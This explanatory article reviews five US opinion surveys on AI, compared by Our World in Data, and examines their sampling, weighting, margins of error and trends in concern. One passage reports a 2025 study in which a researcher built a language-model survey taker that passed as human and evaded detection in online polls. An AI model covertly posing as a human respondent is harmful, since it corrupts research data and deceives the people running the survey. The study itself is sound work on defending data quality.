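# What Americans think of AI: Our World in Data's comparison of five surveys

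## What Our World in Data compared, and how it chose the surveys

In November 2026 the website Our World in Data published Max Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a short commentary with a single chart comparing five opinion surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, although the pollsters asked quite different questions. Roser is an economist who founded Our World in Data, which publishes charts and research on long-run trends in subjects such as health, poverty and energy.

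People who argue about AI online are not a representative sample of the country, so Roser turned to surveys. He was wary of these too, because results can change a good deal when a pollster alters a few words or the answer options. A reader of one survey cannot tell how much of the result is due to opinion and how much to phrasing. If five pollsters word the question differently and negative answers outnumber positive ones each time, no single phrasing can be the cause.

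This reasoning would fail if all five questions were slanted the same way. Five questions are also limited support for a claim as broad as "No matter how you ask", because Roser took one broad question from each survey and the pollsters had asked others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, also has results for thirteen areas of life, from medical research to children's safety online.

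The article makes these claims:

- The negative answer has a lead in every survey, a lead being the negative share minus the positive share, in percentage points.
- Wording still matters to the size of the shares. When pollsters offer a middle answer, such as "equally concerned and excited", many people take it.
- Few Americans are enthusiastic. Only 9% chose the positive answer in two of the surveys.
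- Strong feelings are mostly negative: in one survey 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".
- Worry extends to the worst outcomes, with 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. This number comes from a separate poll of September 2026, which is not one of the five in the chart.
- Concern crosses party lines. About half of Republicans and somewhat more than half of Democrats are more concerned than excited.
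- The AI industry will have to take these concerns much more seriously if it wants the public's trust.

The last of these is advice, and the surveys support only part of it. They can show that the worries are widespread, but asking people how they feel about AI can't settle whether companies have neglected those worries so far.

### The five surveys

Roser's one condition for including a pollster was that it use a probability sample, in which people are chosen at random from nearly the whole population and each has a known chance of being asked. He says that all five pollsters also weight their results to match the US adult population and publish their full questions and results, in a document pollsters call a topline. Without the exact question and the full list of answers, nobody could explain why one pollster found 39% negative and another 57%.

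The survey at the top of Roser's chart comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, whose *Methodology* (2026) documents how it worked. The polling company Gallup runs a yearly survey on business and society with Bentley University in Massachusetts, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers the latest round. The third set of results is in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Connecticut university's own polling institute. Another survey comes from Annenberg, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The most recent survey is ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), which the research company Ipsos carried out for the two news organisations.

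The table lists each survey's design. Survey mode is how the pollster asked the questions, for example in a phone interview or on a web page.

| Pollster | Field dates, 2026 | Adults | Survey mode | What the question is about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Web, with 126 people by phone | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Web | Whether AI does more harm or more good |
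| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Phone, live interviewers | Harm or good in people's day-to-day lives |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Online panel | The effect of AI on the United States over ten years |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Web | Whether AI is good or bad for society |

Almost seven months separate the first interviews from the last. A large shift in opinion during that time would make the surveys harder to compare, but Annenberg asked largely the same people its question in the spring and again in the summer and found no clear change.

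The pollsters also used different interview methods. Four used the web for all or nearly all of their interviews, and Quinnipiac used the phone. People may answer differently on the phone than online, and ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos warn of this where they present their web results alongside older telephone ones. A reader who compares Quinnipiac's percentages with Pew's is therefore comparing surveys that differ in wording, date and interview method.

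### How pollsters find people at random

Four of the five pollsters use standing online panels, which are groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys from time to time. They recruit panel members offline. Pew Research Center has done so by mail since 2018, using a Postal Service file of delivery addresses that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It draws a stratified random sample, which means it divides the addresses into groups and samples randomly from each. Every chosen household receives a letter and a small reward before anyone there has agreed to take part. Pew asks the adult with the next birthday to fill in a recruitment survey. This is a simple way to pick one person more or less at random, rather than letting the keenest member of the household volunteer. Once that person completes the survey, Pew can invite him or her to join the panel.

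Pew draws a new sample from the panel for each survey. In June 2026 it invited 4,069 members by email and text message, or by a call from an interviewer if they take surveys by phone. Of these, 3,488 completed the survey. Each could claim between $5 and $20, depending on how hard their part of the population is to reach.

That makes a response rate of 86%, but only among people already on the panel. Of the people Pew originally tried to reach, just 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active when the June survey began. Multiplying the four rates shows that about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to reach ended up in the results.

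A low response rate can bias a survey when the people who answer differ from those who don't on what the question measures. For opinions of AI, nobody has a true figure to check the results against. Random recruitment does guarantee that people can't volunteer, so someone eager to tell Pew about AI has no way to sign up.

The other panels work similarly, with some differences that matter for a question about technology. Ipsos also draws addresses from the Postal Service file, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025). It recruited by phone until 2009, then switched to addresses, partly to reach more young adults and minority groups. It gives recruits from offline households a tablet or similar device and free internet service. The Gallup Panel has about 100,000 members, recruited through random phone numbers or random addresses. Only about 80,000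 of them can take a web survey by email, so the Bentley survey, which was conducted online, may have missed some of the people who have the least contact with the technology. Annenberg found that people who had not used AI in the past month were more negative than heavy users, so the omission, if it affected Gallup's result at all, probably made it slightly less negative.

Quinnipiac has no panel and draws a new sample for each survey by random-digit dialing. Computers generate phone numbers at random, so unlisted numbers can be selected too, as the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Methodology* explains. Live interviewers then call, mostly in the evening, and try an unanswered number at least three times. Because a landline usually serves a whole household, interviewers calling one ask for the adult with the next birthday. For its May 2026 survey, which used the same method, Quinnipiac University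 Poll (2026) completed 1,184 interviews on cell phones and 132 on landlines.

Quinnipiac describes a random sample as one in which everyone has an equal chance of selection, though in practice the chances are not quite equal. Someone with both a landline and a cell phone can be called two ways, while someone who shares a landline with three other adults has a one-in-four chance of being picked when it rings. The chances don't have to be equal, because a pollster that knows roughly how they differ can correct for the differences afterwards.

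### What weighting and the margin of error can do

Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. If adults under 30 are 20% of the country but only 10% of respondents, the pollster counts each of their answers twice and each older person's answer about 0.9 times, which gives both groups the right share of the total.

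Real surveys weight for many traits at once. Pew Research Center first gives each panel member a weight based on their chance of being recruited. It then adjusts the weights until the sample agrees with official or high-quality figures on age, gender, education, race, region and years lived in the United States. Pew also matches how often people volunteer, how often they use the internet, their religion, their party, and whether and how they voted in 2024. This adjustment also lets Pew interview extra people from a small group, as it did with Asian Americans in June, and then reduce that group to its true share. Finally, Pew trims the most extreme weights so that a few people don't have too much influence on the results.

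Weighting works only on traits that the pollster has measured and for which a trustworthy national figure exists. If young adults who answer surveys are more worried about AI than those who don't, counting the respondents twice gives their worry more influence without correcting the bias. No census measures how Americans feel about new technology. Internet use is probably the closest trait on Pew's list, and it is reassuring that Pew includes it. Annenberg's topline has a shorter list of age, sex, race, education and region. Quinnipiac's May survey used much the same set, plus party and 2024 vote.

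Weighting also costs some precision, which appears in the margin of error: the range around a result that chance in sampling would produce in 95 of 100 repeated surveys. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and it is widest when *p* is one half. With Annenberg's 1,320 people this comes to 2.7 percentage points. But unequal weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. Pollsters express the loss as a design effect, and Annenberg Public Policy Center puts its own at 1.67, so the 1,320 interviews are worth about 790 from a simple random sample. The margin grows by the square root of 1.67, to roughly the 3.5 points that Annenberg reports. Quinnipiac's is 3.3 points, that of ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos 2 points, and Pew's 1.8.

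These margins apply to one share at a time. A lead is less certain, because each percentage point that moves from the negative answer to the positive one changes the lead by two points. When nearly everyone picks a side, the margin on the lead is about twice the published figure. Sampling error still cannot explain Roser's result. The smallest of the five leads is 15 points, in the survey for ABC News and The Washington Post, where the doubled margin is about 4. Margins are also wider for subgroups. Pew's is 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party.

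The margin of error measures only the chance variation that comes from drawing a random sample. A leading question, a bad list of answers or a refusal to take part can each shift a result by more than 2 or 3 points without changing the margin. Pew includes a similar caution with its table of margins. The article compares differently worded questions, which addresses the errors that come from wording. This does much less about refusals, since a person who dislikes surveys will tend to turn down all five pollsters.

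### Why Roser left out opt-in panels

Many published polls on AI use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, usually for small rewards. According to Gallup, panel companies recruit members through online advertisements, customer lists and professional directories, and most also let people sign up without an invitation. Some surveys instead recruit visitors to a website. With any of these methods, pollsters don't know a given American's chance of ending up in the sample, which they would need to know for a probability sample.

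Roser's example is a December 2023 poll by The Economist and the polling company YouGov, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The figure made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). In January 2024, Pew Research Center put five of the poll's questions, in the same words and format, to 5,140 adults on its random panel. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) reports that 3% of those under 30 agreed with the statement, the same share as in every other age group. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults also wanted abortion to be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

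Pew blames "bogus respondents", people who click through a survey as fast as they can to collect the reward. Many of them seem to claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because that gets them past screening questions. Pew tested this in 2022 by asking an opt-in sample whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those claiming to be under 30 and 24% of those claiming to be Hispanic said yes, though the true share rounds to zero.

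Pew would not have chosen the Holocaust question's wording, because people with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them and because "myth" is an unclear word. Pew also writes that opt-in polls can do about as well as more traditional surveys on elections. Their errors are largest for rare opinions and for a few groups.

Negative views of AI are common, so the Holocaust example overstates the error that Roser's rule prevents here. If one respondent in ten is bogus, and all the bogus respondents agree with a statement that 3% of sincere people accept, the poll will show 13% agreeing. But if the same tenth choose at random among three answers to a question on AI, where 52% of sincere people are negative and 9% positive, the poll will show about 50% negative and 11% positive. The negative lead falls only from 43 points to about 39. An opt-in panel could still mislead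 in other ways, for example by attracting people who spend much of their time online and like new technology, and nobody can calculate the size of that error without knowing each person's chance of selection. Still, the rule matters less for which side is ahead than for the exact shares, especially the small positive ones and the results among young people.

Our World in Data also doesn't apply the rule everywhere. Its *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) uses two recurring YouGov surveys because comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. That is a reasonable trade-off for studying change over time, since a trend can still show up in a panel with a steady bias. Roser wanted to know where opinion stands now, and he had better surveys for that.

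AI has itself become a reason to distrust online samples. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, built an autonomous survey taker from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The program answered like a person and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the study's abstract.

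Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI may cause difficulties for surveys but argue that Westwood overstates his case and conflates distinct risks. The journal rejected their reply, and they posted it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies paid online participants, and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by Leib Litman, who traced much of what looks like automated answering to people abroad who know little English and fill in surveys for money.

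Either kind of fraud is far easier on a panel with open registration. A bot cannot enrol itself in a panel that mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses, and it would have to hold a conversation to complete a Quinnipiac phone interview. But a genuine member of a randomly recruited panel could still have a chatbot fill in the form and collect the $5.

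## Pew: more concerned or more excited

Pew Research Center asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). "More concerned" therefore led "more excited" by 43 points. Pew varies which of these two answers comes first, so that neither benefits from its position, and always puts "equally" last.

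### One jump, then a flat line

Pew has asked the question six times since 2021. The table gives percentages of all adults and leaves out the few who didn't answer.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Lead of "more concerned" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 19 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 23 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 |
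| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 43 |

The share answering "more concerned" rose by 15 points over the whole period, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In those months, the share answering "equally" fell by 10 points and the share answering "more excited" fell by 5.

Since then concern has stayed between 50% and 52%. The 2024 and 2026 results differ by 1 point, less than the difference of about 2.4 points that chance alone could produce, given the surveys' margins of error of 1.6 and 1.8 points. Although the total has barely changed, concern has risen among adults under 30 and fallen among those aged 50 to 64, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

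ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the jump. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, less than two weeks before Pew's December survey began. By the next summer, chatbots were widely covered in the news, and some well-known AI researchers had publicly warned that the technology could escape human control. Most people can't have formed their opinion by using ChatGPT, because only 18% of adults had tried it in 2023, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

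Growing awareness of AI explains less of the rise in concern than one might expect. The share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33% between the two surveys. But Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that concern also rose within each group, from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points, to 58%, among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned in both surveys, so if some people had simply moved from "a little" to "a lot" and adopted their new group's views, total concern would have fallen slightly. By February 2026, concern had barely moved since the jump, though awareness had kept growing. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who had heard a lot by then at 48%. What people heard in early 2023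 probably mattered more than how much they heard.

People may also now mean something different by "AI". A commentator quoted by TechNewsWorld argued that people who answered in 2021 were thinking of very different technologies. If so, many Americans were wary of a new product with the same name, rather than changing their minds about the old one. In February 2026, about three in ten adults named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, and 8% named robots or science fiction. That fits the argument, but Gottfried and colleagues were asking this question for the first time, so there is no 2021 figure to compare.

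Pew's yearly totals aren't enough to show which of these explanations is right. The two surveys were more than seven months apart, with no reading in between, so anything that happened in that time could be a cause.

### The different wording of 2021

In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". It opened the question by explaining that such programs "are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. This older wording could have made concern look lower than it was, because "computer programs" sounds tamer than "artificial intelligence" by itself, and speech recognition is a more harmless example than people might think of unprompted.

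The results give little sign that the new wording affected concern. Between 2021, with the old wording, and 2022, with the new one, the "more concerned" and "equally" shares each rose by 1 point. The "more excited" share fell by 3, which could be a small effect of the wording or a real change over thirteen months. The new wording could have had a large effect on concern only if opinion had moved about as far in the opposite direction. If the new wording added 5 points, for example, actual concern would have had to fall by about 4. That is possible, but there is no particular reason to expect it. A split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of one sample get the two wordings, would have shown whether the wording made a difference.

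The difference was also somewhat smaller in practice than Pew's footnote suggests. In the 2024 results, published in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025), the item printed just before the concerned-or-excited question is about how much people have heard about AI, and it begins with nearly the same definition. So at least in 2024, Pew had mostly moved the definition to an earlier question. In June 2026 the concerned-or-excited question came first among the AI questions Pew published, with no definition before it, and concern was only 2 points higher than a year earlier.

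Roser starts the series in 2021 and describes the change of wording in an endnote. He writes that concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one then and by more than five to one now. Starting in December 2022 would avoid the change of wording and make the earlier ratio about two and a half to one. This hardly weakens his point, since the big jump came later.

Pew also changed its survey mode. Its panel took surveys entirely online until June 2024, and since then some members have answered by phone. The change came a year after the jump, so it can't have been the cause.

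### A balance of feelings, and judgements of benefit and harm

Pew asks whether people feel more concern or more excitement about AI, but not how strong either feeling is. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is very worried about it. The "equally" group includes people with strong mixed feelings and probably also people who don't much care, because Pew doesn't offer "neither" or "not sure" as answers.

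The question also doesn't measure whether people think AI is beneficial or harmful. People can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm, just as a patient can be far more worried than excited about an operation and still be sure that it is a good idea. Excitement is also a lot to expect, even from people willing to use AI. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of adults in Pew's 2025 survey would let AI help with their day-to-day activities at least a little, but only 10% were more excited than concerned.

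Finally, Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, so an objection to the speed of change can be counted as concern about the technology. In February 2026, 63% of adults said AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

Feelings also depend on what the AI is for. In the 2021 survey reported by Pew Research Center (2022), 57% of adults were at least somewhat excited about AI that could do household chores. For repetitive tasks at work, 46% were excited and 26% concerned, and for diagnosing medical problems, 40% were excited and 35% concerned. But only 9% were excited about AI that could make important life decisions for people or know their thoughts. People answering the general question decide for themselves which uses to consider.

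In other surveys, Pew has asked whether AI will be beneficial or harmful, and the answers are still more often negative than positive, but by smaller margins. In February 2026 it asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years, with five answers from "very positive" to "very negative" and a separate "not sure" (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Forty percent expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one and 31% an equal mix, while 13% were not sure. When Pew asked about the impact on "you, personally", the negative lead shrank to 8 points, with 31% negative and 23% positive.

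Only 16% expect AI to be good for society, but that is nearly twice the 9% who are more excited than concerned. Some people evidently think AI will do good without being excited about it. Negative answers lead positive ones by 24 points on the question about society and by 43 points on the one about feelings. The two surveys were four months apart and offered different lists of answers, so the difference in results may not be due only to asking what people expect instead of how they feel.

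Pew's 20-year question is also not good evidence of a trend, because its wording changed. About 34% expected a negative effect on "the U.S." in 2024, and 40% expected a negative effect on "society" in 2026. Some of the 6-point difference may come from the new wording.

In 2025 Pew asked people to rate the risks and the benefits of AI for society separately. Unlike a single scale, this let people say they expected both large benefits and large risks. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% rated the risks as high and 25% rated the benefits as high.

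### Reasons in people's own words

In 2021, Pew also asked people who had chosen a side to explain why, and sorted their answers into categories. Among those more concerned than excited, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% mentioned a loss of human connection and qualities. Eight percent worried that AI would become too powerful, and 8% that people would misuse it. Among those more excited, 31% said AI could make life and society better, and 13% mentioned saving time and working more efficiently. One man in his thirties hoped it would help with world hunger, pollution and climate change.

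These percentages are shares of each side, so they represent small parts of the population. The 19% who mentioned jobs were about 7% of all adults. About a fifth of those asked the follow-up question left it blank.

Pew collected reasons again in 2025, this time from people who rated AI's risks to society as high. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. The most common worry, at 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections. One teacher wrote that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving for themselves, and that AI is slowly taking this over. The next most common worries were inaccurate information (18%), loss of control over AI (17%), misuse (11%) and lost jobs (9%). A notable number of people mentioned the films *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space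 Odyssey*. Yam thinks decades of such stories may have primed Americans to distrust AI in a way they were never primed to distrust smartphones.

Answers to Pew's other questions in 2025 also show worry about human abilities. Half of adults said AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5% said it would make them better. For creative thinking, 53% said worse and 16% said better.

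Jobs fell from the top of the list in 2021 to fifth place in 2025, but Pew asked different people a different question in 2025, so the drop doesn't mean that Americans had stopped worrying about jobs. People explaining how they feel about AI in daily life may well think of work, while people explaining a risk to society may think of children or the news. People also answer an open question with only what comes to mind first. When Pew asked directly about job loss in 2024, 56% of adults were extremely or very concerned about it.

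More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In August 2024, 64% of adults said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, and in June 2026 McClain and Park found 71%. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times, while the shares who expected little difference or weren't sure both shrank. The 7-point rise is much larger than chance would produce with samples of this size.

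Over the same two years, overall concern went from 51% to 52%. One reason for the small change may be that people who are already more concerned than excited have no way to report becoming more worried. Their worry could therefore be deepening even when Pew's main series is flat.

### How AI experts answered the same question

In 2024 Pew also put its question to people who work on AI (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Pew listed authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024, covering business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, and looked for those living in the United States. Between August and October, 1,013 of them completed the survey. Nobody has reliable figures on the makeup of this profession, so Pew could not weight the answers, and the results represent only the experts who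 responded.

| Answer, 2024 | Public, % | AI experts, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 38 |
| More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
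| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24 | 76 |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55 | 57 |

The experts' answers suggest that Pew's wording doesn't push people strongly towards concern. If it did, it should have pushed the experts too, but "more excited" had a 32-point lead among them. The wording might still nudge people who have no firm opinion, but it allows a positive answer, which most of the public doesn't give.

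It is less clear what the gap between experts and the public shows about AI. Experts know much more about the technology, though not necessarily about how schools, employers or families will cope with it, and they have a stake in it. In the interview with Yam, the host suggested that people who expected AI to do harm might not have gone into the field, and she agreed that they might not have stayed. A third of adults weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, compared with 9% of the experts, so much of public opinion may still be unsettled.

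Differences in background explain at most part of the gap between experts and the public. Men are more positive about AI than women, and this difference was large among the experts, with 53% of men and 30% of women more excited than concerned. But even the women experts were nearly three times as likely as the general public to be more excited than concerned. Education matters too, but in 2021, 32% of college graduates and 40% of other adults were more concerned than excited, a much smaller difference than the one between experts and the public.

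The two groups shared some concerns despite their different headline answers. Two thirds of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and only about one in ten in either group expected it to be good for elections. The experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs (62% compared with 33%).

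## Gallup and Bentley University: more harm or more good

Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University asks for a judgement of AI rather than a feeling about it. People say whether they think AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. In May 2026, 52% of the 3,270 adults surveyed chose equal amounts. Another 39% chose more harm, 30 points more than the 9% who chose more good.

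The question is in the present tense, whereas Pew and Annenberg ask about the next ten or twenty years. Someone who thinks AI has been harmless so far but will be dangerous later can truthfully answer "more good".

### Down in 2024, up again in 2026

Gallup has asked the question every spring since 2023. The table shows the answers and two other measures from the same surveys: the share who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and the share who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years. All figures are percentages of adults, except the lead, which is in percentage points.

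| Year | More harm | Equal amounts | More good | Lead of "more harm" | Trust businesses with AI | Expect fewer jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 | 21 | 75 |
| 2024 | 31 | 56 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 75 |
| 2025 | 31 | 57 | 12 | 19 | 31 | 73 |
| 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 30 | 27 | 79 |

Gallup describes 2026 as a cooling "after two years of improving attitudes". This slightly overstates the earlier improvement, because no single measure improved much in both years. The "more harm" share fell by 9 points in the first year and did not change in the second, while trust barely moved in the first year and rose by 8 points in the second. Gallup also writes that more Americans than in past years think AI does more harm than good. The share is higher than in 2024 and 2025, but not higher than in 2023.

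The 8-point rise from 31% to 39% is too large to be chance. Gallup (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.8 points for that year. If the 2026 margin was similar, sampling error alone could shift the difference between the two years by about 4 points. The increase was largest among adults under 30.

Pew's "more concerned" share hardly moved from 2023 to 2026, while Gallup's "more harm" share fell by 9 points and then rose by 8. Both pollsters therefore found opinion in 2026 about where it had been three years before, but their results differ for the years in between. In 2024, some people may have begun to see more good in AI without becoming less concerned about it. Gallup's three answers may also be more sensitive to small changes of mind, since someone who moves from seeing slightly more harm than good to seeing about equal amounts gives a different answer.

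### What people mean by "equal amounts"

The largest group of respondents chose "equal amounts". Gallup has called them neutral, and Tech Brew (2023) reported that half of adults "were split on the question". Some of them presumably weighed the harms against the benefits and found them about even, but others may have no opinion. Gallup's three shares add up to 100% every year, so undecided people apparently had no "not sure" option, and "equal amounts" was the closest answer. It is also an easy choice for someone who wants to move on to the next question.

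People chose the middle answer much less often on other questions in the same surveys, so habit or laziness can't explain most of it. In 2025 Gallup asked whether increased tariffs do more harm or more good, and 16% said an equal mix, with another 9% unsure. In 2026 it asked how people feel about businesses using AI to make advertisements. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports that 49% were negative, 19% positive and 32% neutral. Tariffs are a partisan subject, so many people already have an answer, and an advertisement is easy to picture. A middle answer may be more tempting when the question is about "artificial intelligence" in general, which is neither partisan nor easy to picture.

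Uncertainty probably accounts for more of Gallup's 52%. On Pew's question about the next 20 years, 31% chose an equal mix and 13% chose "not sure", so about three in ten of the people who took neither side were unsure. If the same were true of Gallup's respondents, roughly 15 of the 52 points would be people who were unsure and 37 would be people who thought the harm and good were equal. This is only a rough estimate, because Pew's question was about the future and offered more answers. Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that the "not sure" share is higher on some AI questions, in the high teens or low twenties.

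The survey has some evidence of its own. If "equal amounts" mostly meant "I don't know", people who think they know a lot about AI should rarely choose it. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 31% of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable said more harm and 22% more good. That leaves about 47% for equal amounts, compared with 56% of all adults. The middle answer is less popular with this group, then, but nearly half of them still gave it. (They numbered only about 500, so these shares could be off by around 7 points.)

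Many people who answer "equal amounts" evidently have definite worries about AI but think that something else makes up for them. In 2024, 88% of those who saw more harm in AI expected it to reduce the number of jobs, as did 59% of those who saw more good. The figure for all respondents was 75%, so about seven in ten of the "equal amounts" group must have expected the same. A similar calculation suggests that about a quarter of them had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 55% of those who saw more harm and 16% of those who saw more good.

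Gallup could test this further with a split-ballot experiment, offering "not sure" to a random half of the sample to see how much the share choosing "equal amounts" shrinks. It could also ask people to rate the harm and the good separately, as Pew did with risks and benefits. The Gallup Panel is longitudinal, so its members can take surveys repeatedly over the years (Gallup, 2024), and Gallup could ask the same people again a year later. Those with a considered view should mostly give the same answer, unless events have changed their minds, while those who were guessing should answer less consistently.

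### Trust in businesses

Gallup's question on trust has no neutral option. People can say they trust businesses to use AI responsibly "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". In 2026, 27% chose "a lot" or "some", which leaves about 73% for the other two answers. The fall from 31% the year before is only slightly larger than chance could produce, and Gallup says the decline was not large. Before 2026, the share answering "not at all" had fallen from 38% in 2023 to 33% and then 28%.

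Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. Gallup (2026) reports that only 41% of adults trust businesses to act in society's best interest, in a question that doesn't mention AI. AI appears to lower trust by about another 14 points, though the two questions cover different things. The share who say businesses have a positive effect on people's lives also fell over the year, from 65% to 61%, which may have reduced trust in their use of AI. The survey was about business, and eight in ten people said companies had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits, so respondents may have had company behaviour in mind when they judged AI.

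In 2024 Gallup asked people to choose, from a list, up to two things businesses could do to reduce concern about AI. The survey found that 57% chose being transparent about how they use AI, and no other option passed 34%. Few people would object to transparency as an option, and choosing it doesn't show that it would reduce their concern.

### Jobs

Job losses are the most widespread worry in the survey. In 2026, 79% of respondents thought AI would reduce the total number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73%. Only 6% expected more jobs, according to Semafor, the same share as in 2023. *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (Marken and Nicola, 2023) reported that in that first survey, 80% of people without a bachelor's degree expected losses, compared with 68% of graduates.

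Other pollsters get lower figures. Pew, which asks about the next 20 years, found in June 2026 that 71% expected job losses. A poll by CBS News (2026) in the same month as Gallup's found that 65% expected AI to decrease the number of available jobs, 17% expected no effect and 18% expected an increase, three times Gallup's share. CBS News set no time limit, so some of its respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two. Differences in how the pollsters found their respondents could also explain some of the gap. All three polls found that a clear majority expected job losses.

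At least 40% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but don't think it does more harm than good, since 79% expect fewer jobs and 39% see more harm than good. They may believe that the benefits are worth the lost jobs, or that the losses are still to come and so don't count towards what AI does now.

### AI compared with people

Gallup has also asked whether AI does particular tasks better than people, about as well or worse. In 2023, AI got its least favourable ratings for recommending whom a company should hire, driving and giving medical advice, with about two thirds of adults saying it was worse than people at each. These three uses also worried people most in Gallup's 2024 and 2025 surveys, with around eight in ten at least somewhat concerned about each.

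By 2026 the share saying AI was worse than a person had fallen by 7 points for driving, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now say AI is about as good as a person, rather than better. Opinion on hiring recommendations hardly changed. Most people still rate AI below a human driver or doctor. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) covers a separate Gallup poll in which fewer than a third had at least some confidence in financial advice from AI, compared with 79% for financial advisers.

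Homework help is the only task on which the share of Americans who say AI does better than people has grown, from 26% to 29%. In 2023, 60% said AI was at least as good as people at helping students with coursework. About 40% said it was worse, which was more than the 26% who said it was better, but not a majority. Gallup's summary that Americans believe AI performs worse than people on every task it asked about in both years is therefore too strong for homework help.

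Between 2023 and 2026, Americans came to think somewhat better of AI's abilities, but the share who think it does more harm than good ended almost where it began. So low opinions of its abilities are unlikely to be the main reason people call it harmful. People who fear that AI will take their work may worry more as it becomes more capable.

### Why growing familiarity need not be the cause

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, and the "more harm" share rose from 31% to 39%. The summary of Wilkins (2026), a report for the technology site Futurism, says only that the two trends coincide, but its headline, *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, implies that people dislike AI more once they know it better.

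Even if the additional 6% who now call themselves knowledgeable had all switched to "more harm", they would account for only 6 of the 8 points. People who already felt knowledgeable could also have learned more and soured on AI, but the rise from 64% to 70% is no evidence of that.

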